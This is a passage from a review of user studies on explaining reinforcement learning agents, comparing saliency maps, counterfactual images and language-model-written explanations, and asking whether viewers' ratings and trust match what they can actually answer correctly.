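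Unlike the world-model images, which show one moment, *ACTER* (2024) explains failures over several steps by searching for a different sequence of recent actions that would have avoided them. In a highway simulation, it found an alternative for 89% of 247 crashes. In the user study, 60 people recruited through Prolific saw ten crashes with explanations. Half saw the complete alternative sequences, while the others saw only which past actions could be changed. Everyone then had to work out which action to change, and how, in nine new crashes. Seeing the complete sequences did not make people better at diagnosing or correcting the new failures.

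### Counting correct answers

The table shows how each display affected the share of correct answers, or the score, on questions with a right answer. It leaves out VisionMask and Concept-PPO because their studies included no such questions about an agent.

| Display | Viewers | Question | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARFA map | Rated chess players | What is the best move? | 56.7% | 72.4% |
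| Olson and colleagues' images | Non-experts | Which agent is flawed? | 57% | 90% |
| GANterfactual-RL image | Online participants | Which object matters most? | 0.80 of 3 | 1.65 of 3 |
| GANterfactual-RL image | Online participants | Which agent suits the goal? | – | No significant gain |
| World-model image | Online participants | What caused the failure? | 26.5% | 64.9% |
| Alternative actions (*ACTER*) | Online participants | How could the agent avoid this crash? | – | No gain |

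The only redesigned map in the table is SARFA's, and it was tested on experts answering questions about chess, so there is no evidence yet that computing saliency better helps lay viewers understand an agent. Lay viewers did improve when they saw pictures of a changed situation, but none of those studies had a group with saliency maps. Reward bars have also led to more correct answers, and Septon and colleagues chose to study them because saliency maps had fallen short.

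Viewers improved most on questions they could answer by comparing pictures, such as finding the ship that never moves or the object that is missing from the kitchen. In both studies, the researchers had built the fault into the agent. Viewers did not improve when they had to apply what they had learned to a new crash or combine it with knowledge of the game. Maps and reward bars also did not improve viewers' predictions in Anderson and colleagues' strategy game. So far, these displays seem more useful for finding a specific fault than for predicting what an agent will do.

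It is unclear how well the pictures would work in more complex environments. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactuals for these agents only in simplified ones, such as grid worlds and Atari games. Olson and colleagues' generator also sometimes lost small objects such as bullets, which can decide a game.

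### Text and maps on request

After their saliency study, Huber and colleagues proposed keeping the map as it is but adding text to explain it and showing it only when the viewer asks. The text could give the reason for an action, which the colours leave out, such as "the agent is moving left because the ghost on the right is dangerous". That reason would need to come from a reliable source, since a fluent caption based on a vague map could make viewers confident in a weak guess that is wrong.

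Admoni and colleagues have tested replacing video with a language model's description of each agent's behaviour. None of the saliency studies described so far compared a map alone with the same map plus an explanation of what it showed. In most of them, participants received general instructions beforehand on how to read the maps, but these evidently weren't enough for everyone.

Showing maps on request would reduce clutter and let people focus on the moments that puzzle them. Olson and colleagues imagine a similar tool for counterfactuals, in which a user watches a replay and asks about key frames. They did not let participants choose freely in their study because many possible requests produced no visible change and people would have needed guidance.

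In 2017, Hayes and Shah built a system that lets users ask what an agent would do in situations they specify. Puri and colleagues point out that it depends on hand-made descriptions of the state, which are often impractical for agents that learn from the screen. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) is more recent work on the interactive approach. However, the saliency studies described so far did not compare maps on request with maps that are always visible, so they cannot show whether letting viewers choose when to see a map would help.

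Such a comparison would also need to record how often people ask for a map. Participants in the GANterfactual-RL study had to move a slider to see a counterfactual, and the researchers planned for the possibility that some never would. Viewers who already believe they understand an agent have little reason to request a map, though they may need it most.

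## Do viewers who like or trust a map understand it better?

Researchers often measure *felt understanding* by asking viewers whether an explanation was clear, helpful or satisfying. *Tested understanding* is what viewers can do with the explanation, such as predict an action, name the agent's goal or pick the better of two agents. Most people in the VisionMask study found its maps helpful, but nobody tested what they had learned.

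Trust ratings are even harder to interpret, because more trust is not always better. Huber and colleagues adopt Lee and See's 2004 definition of *appropriate trust* as trust that matches what a system can do.

### When trust rises in every agent

Suppose viewers judge two agents, one that completes 90% of its tasks and one that completes 40%. The table shows the success rate viewers expect from each agent with no display and with each of two displays. All the numbers are invented.

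| Agent | Real success rate | Expected, no display | Expected, display A | Expected, display B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| Bad | 40% | 60% | 80% | 45% |

Display A raises viewers' trust in both agents by 20 points. This makes their rating of the good agent more accurate, because they had underrated it. But they had already overrated the bad agent by 20 points, and now they overrate it by 40. Their average error is still 25 points, and they still cannot tell which agent is better.

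The harm comes when people act on their trust. Suppose a viewer succeeds at a task 70% of the time, and hands it to either of two agents if that agent seems likely to do better. Without a display, the viewer keeps every task, so the success rate stays at 70%. With display A, the viewer hands tasks to both agents, and the average success rate falls to 65%. With display B, the viewer hands tasks only to the good agent, and the average rises to 80%. A study that measured only trust would rank display A higher, because viewers expect the agents to succeed 80% of the time on average with display A, and 65% with display B.

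A display could have this effect just by looking professional, which it can do whether the agent is good or bad. To detect the problem, researchers need to show the display with agents of different quality. Huber and colleagues did this by asking participants which of two Pacman agents should play for them. Their question tests whether people trust the better agent more, but not whether they trust either one the right amount. Someone who expected success rates of 95% and 90% from the two agents in the table would choose correctly and still rely on the bad one far too much.

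### Satisfaction with the Pacman videos

Huber and colleagues also measured satisfaction. After each task, participants used a five-point scale to rate statements about the videos, such as whether they had enough detail and whether they gave an idea of the agents' strategies. The table compares participants' average ratings after the first task with their scores for picking the objects that mattered to each agent.

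| Video | Satisfaction (1–5) | Score for picking objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 3.17 | 1.50 |
| Random moments with maps | 3.12 | 0.73 |
| Selected moments | 3.63 | 2.50 |
| Selected moments with maps | 3.52 | 2.55 |

Well-chosen moments raised both scores and satisfaction ratings, with maps (p = .035 for satisfaction) and without them (p = .021). But among people who saw random moments, those with maps scored half as high as those without and were about equally satisfied. If the lower score was not due to chance, the satisfaction ratings did not reflect it.

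In the second task, selected moments helped people without maps choose the better agent but did not significantly increase their satisfaction (p = .147). Adding maps did not significantly increase satisfaction in either task.

The ratings of the groups with and without maps are not perfectly comparable, because people with maps also rated whether the green highlighting was useful. Disliking the highlighting could lower their average even if they liked everything else. Group averages also cannot show whether the more satisfied people within a group gave better answers.

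In the *GANterfactual-RL* study, people who saw the new counterfactual images were better at picking objects than people who saw only the original game images, but Huber and colleagues report that they were no more satisfied. They were probably less satisfied, because the one-sided test for an increase gave p = .996, and the same test for a decrease would give about .004. People who saw images from the older generator also scored higher on average than those without counterfactuals, but rated their satisfaction lower (3.20 versus 3.77). Studying altered images takes effort, and people who never saw them may not have realised how much they were missing.

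### Confident answers about an agent's goal

The goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues compared how well people felt they understood with how well they did on the same questions. Each of the 100 participants tried to identify the goals of Ms. Pacman agents from four kinds of explanation: a video of a similar situation from training, a forecast of the next 40 rewards in words and a chart, a sentence stating the agent's next action, and a SARFA saliency map. They answered four questions with each kind and then rated it on five-point scales.

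| Explanation | Correct goals | Confidence | Ease | Felt understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 2.94 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing among the four goals would be correct 25% of the time. Viewers gave the sentence about the next action almost the same rating for understanding as the video, although it barely helped them identify the agent's goal. "Pacman moves left" is easy to understand, but an agent could move left while pursuing any of the four goals. Viewers also found the saliency map easier to understand than the reward forecast, but gave fewer correct answers with it.

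Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. With the saliency map, they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, but only 23.9% of those were correct. With the video, accuracy rose from 31.2% for "unconfident" answers to 60.3% for "very confident" ones. (Five "very unconfident" answers were an exception, as four were correct.) Confidence was therefore a useful guide to accuracy with the video but nearly useless with the map. This makes sense if the map contained little to distinguish one goal from another, because participants could not then tell a good guess from a bad one.

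Towers and colleagues conclude that ratings cannot determine whether an explanation works. That may be slightly too strong, because the video ranked first on both accuracy and every rating. But anyone choosing among the other three explanations by rating would have picked the sentence about the next action over the more informative reward forecast.

Every group in the study received an explanation, and there were no attention checks after the opening questions. Several participants wrote that the task or the explanations were confusing, and the agents occasionally made moves that were poor for their goals. These problems may have lowered accuracy, but they do not justify the participants' confidence.

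### Explanations written by a language model

Huber and colleagues proposed adding text to saliency maps. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested text written by a language model, though not for reinforcement learning agents. Their seven examples came from systems that predict things such as a person's job from a biography, a patient's risk of death, or demand for rental bikes. Most of the displays were charts, but one was a saliency heatmap marking a suspected defect on a circuit board.

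The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol images of the displays and background on each system, and asked it to explain them. In August 2026 they recruited 128 people through Prolific, who saw all seven displays twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Half of the design reversed this order. For each display, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with "I understand how the model works" and with a statement that they trusted its prediction.

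With the text, felt understanding rose by 0.351 points, from about 3.6 to 4.0, and trust rose by 0.255 points, from about 3.8 to 4.0. Felt understanding rose most for the circuit-board heatmap, by 0.53 points. People who used explanation tools less often gained more. An earlier test with 63 people and text from an older model, GPT-4o, gave similar results.

The study did not test whether people understood the displays accurately. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could mean either that the text helped people understand the displays or that it only made them think they did. They recommend that future studies include comprehension checks and error-detection tasks.

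Their statistical analysis links nearly all of the increase in trust (0.239 of the 0.255 points) to the increase in felt understanding. This does not help decide between the two possibilities, because trust and felt understanding are both opinions, and a fluent but misleading text could raise both.

The text could also raise people's trust in the systems without helping them understand the displays, because it described the systems' benefits. The researchers had instructed the language model to finish with the benefits for users and to mention any improvements in accuracy from the original research. For the circuit board, the text included the result that heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

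Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, and the difference was not significant. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them time on the display. The study also did not compare reliable systems with unreliable ones, so the increase in trust could resemble either display A or the good half of display B.

### Questions with right answers

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should test whether explanations change what people can do. They illustrate their proposals with a small game in which an agent controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons. Researchers could ask viewers to predict the soldier's next move, choose its goal from a list that includes protecting the villager and dying as soon as possible, or say which change to the scene would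 make it act differently. They can check the answers about the next move and the scene change by running the agent, and they know the goal because they chose the reward.

Each test has drawbacks. People asked to predict the next move may guess correctly, and one move reveals little about an agent that makes thousands. This test also can't be used with explanations that mention the next move, because they would give away the answer. Testing goals requires several agents trained with different rewards. Asking what the agent is trying to do over the next few moves would avoid both extremes, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true short-term goal, so researchers would have to decide on the answer themselves.

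They still recommend collecting ratings, partly because people may not adopt an explanation they dislike. Comparing ratings with test results can reveal viewers who are sure of something false, and who may be worse off than with no explanation. They also advise including a group that sees no explanation, to check whether people's answers are close to random or biased in certain cases.

Two papers from 2026 combine ratings with questions that have right answers. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) explain agents in a strategy game with graphs of how quantities affect one another. An arrow from "blue barracks" to "blue ranged units", for example, means that more barracks lead to more of those units. The researchers tested the graphs on eight people who had each played strategy games for over seven years.

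Participants saw a moment from a game and answered a multiple-choice question about what would happen a few steps later. All eight answers were correct with the graphs, but only four of eight were correct without them, even though participants in that condition could look back at earlier moments and see estimated Shapley values for the features. If each person answered one question in each condition, as the totals suggest, four people did better with the graphs and none did worse. If the graphs made no difference, a split this one-sided would occur 12.5% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

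The study's other measures were ratings, which have no right answers. Participants rated whether the graphs were understandable, satisfying and sufficient, and whether they trusted the graphs to capture the agent's behaviour. Most average ratings were above 4 out of 5. However, two seemingly contradictory arrows puzzled one participant until the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off, so the ratings may partly reflect the experimenter's help. To find out whether the trust was appropriate, the researchers would also have needed ratings of a graph that described an agent badly.

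In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) approximate an agent's policy with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. They showed 50 people the tree for a Ms. Pacman agent and four game states, and asked which action the tree would give for each state. They scored the answers for accuracy, recorded how long people took, and asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

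But the right answer is the tree's action, which may differ from the agent's. The researchers also cut the printed tree to three levels to make it readable, but measured how well it imitates the agent using the full tree. The tree branches on 16 features, which are numbers that a network computes from the screen and that have no known meaning. The first branch, for example, depends on whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Someone could therefore follow every branch correctly without learning whether the agent was chasing a pellet or running from a ghost.

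The published test questions add to the uncertainty because they list values only for features 2, 4 and 12. To start at the top of the tree, a reader has to assume that the unlisted features are zero.

An early section of the paper describes a more useful test of trust, in which people would watch clips of the original agent and the simplified tree that imitates it, then rate both. For the experiment itself, the paper reports only a rating of the tree. The full tree scores almost as many points as the agent, so high trust in its play might be deserved. But people who trust any tree they can follow would give a bad one the same rating.
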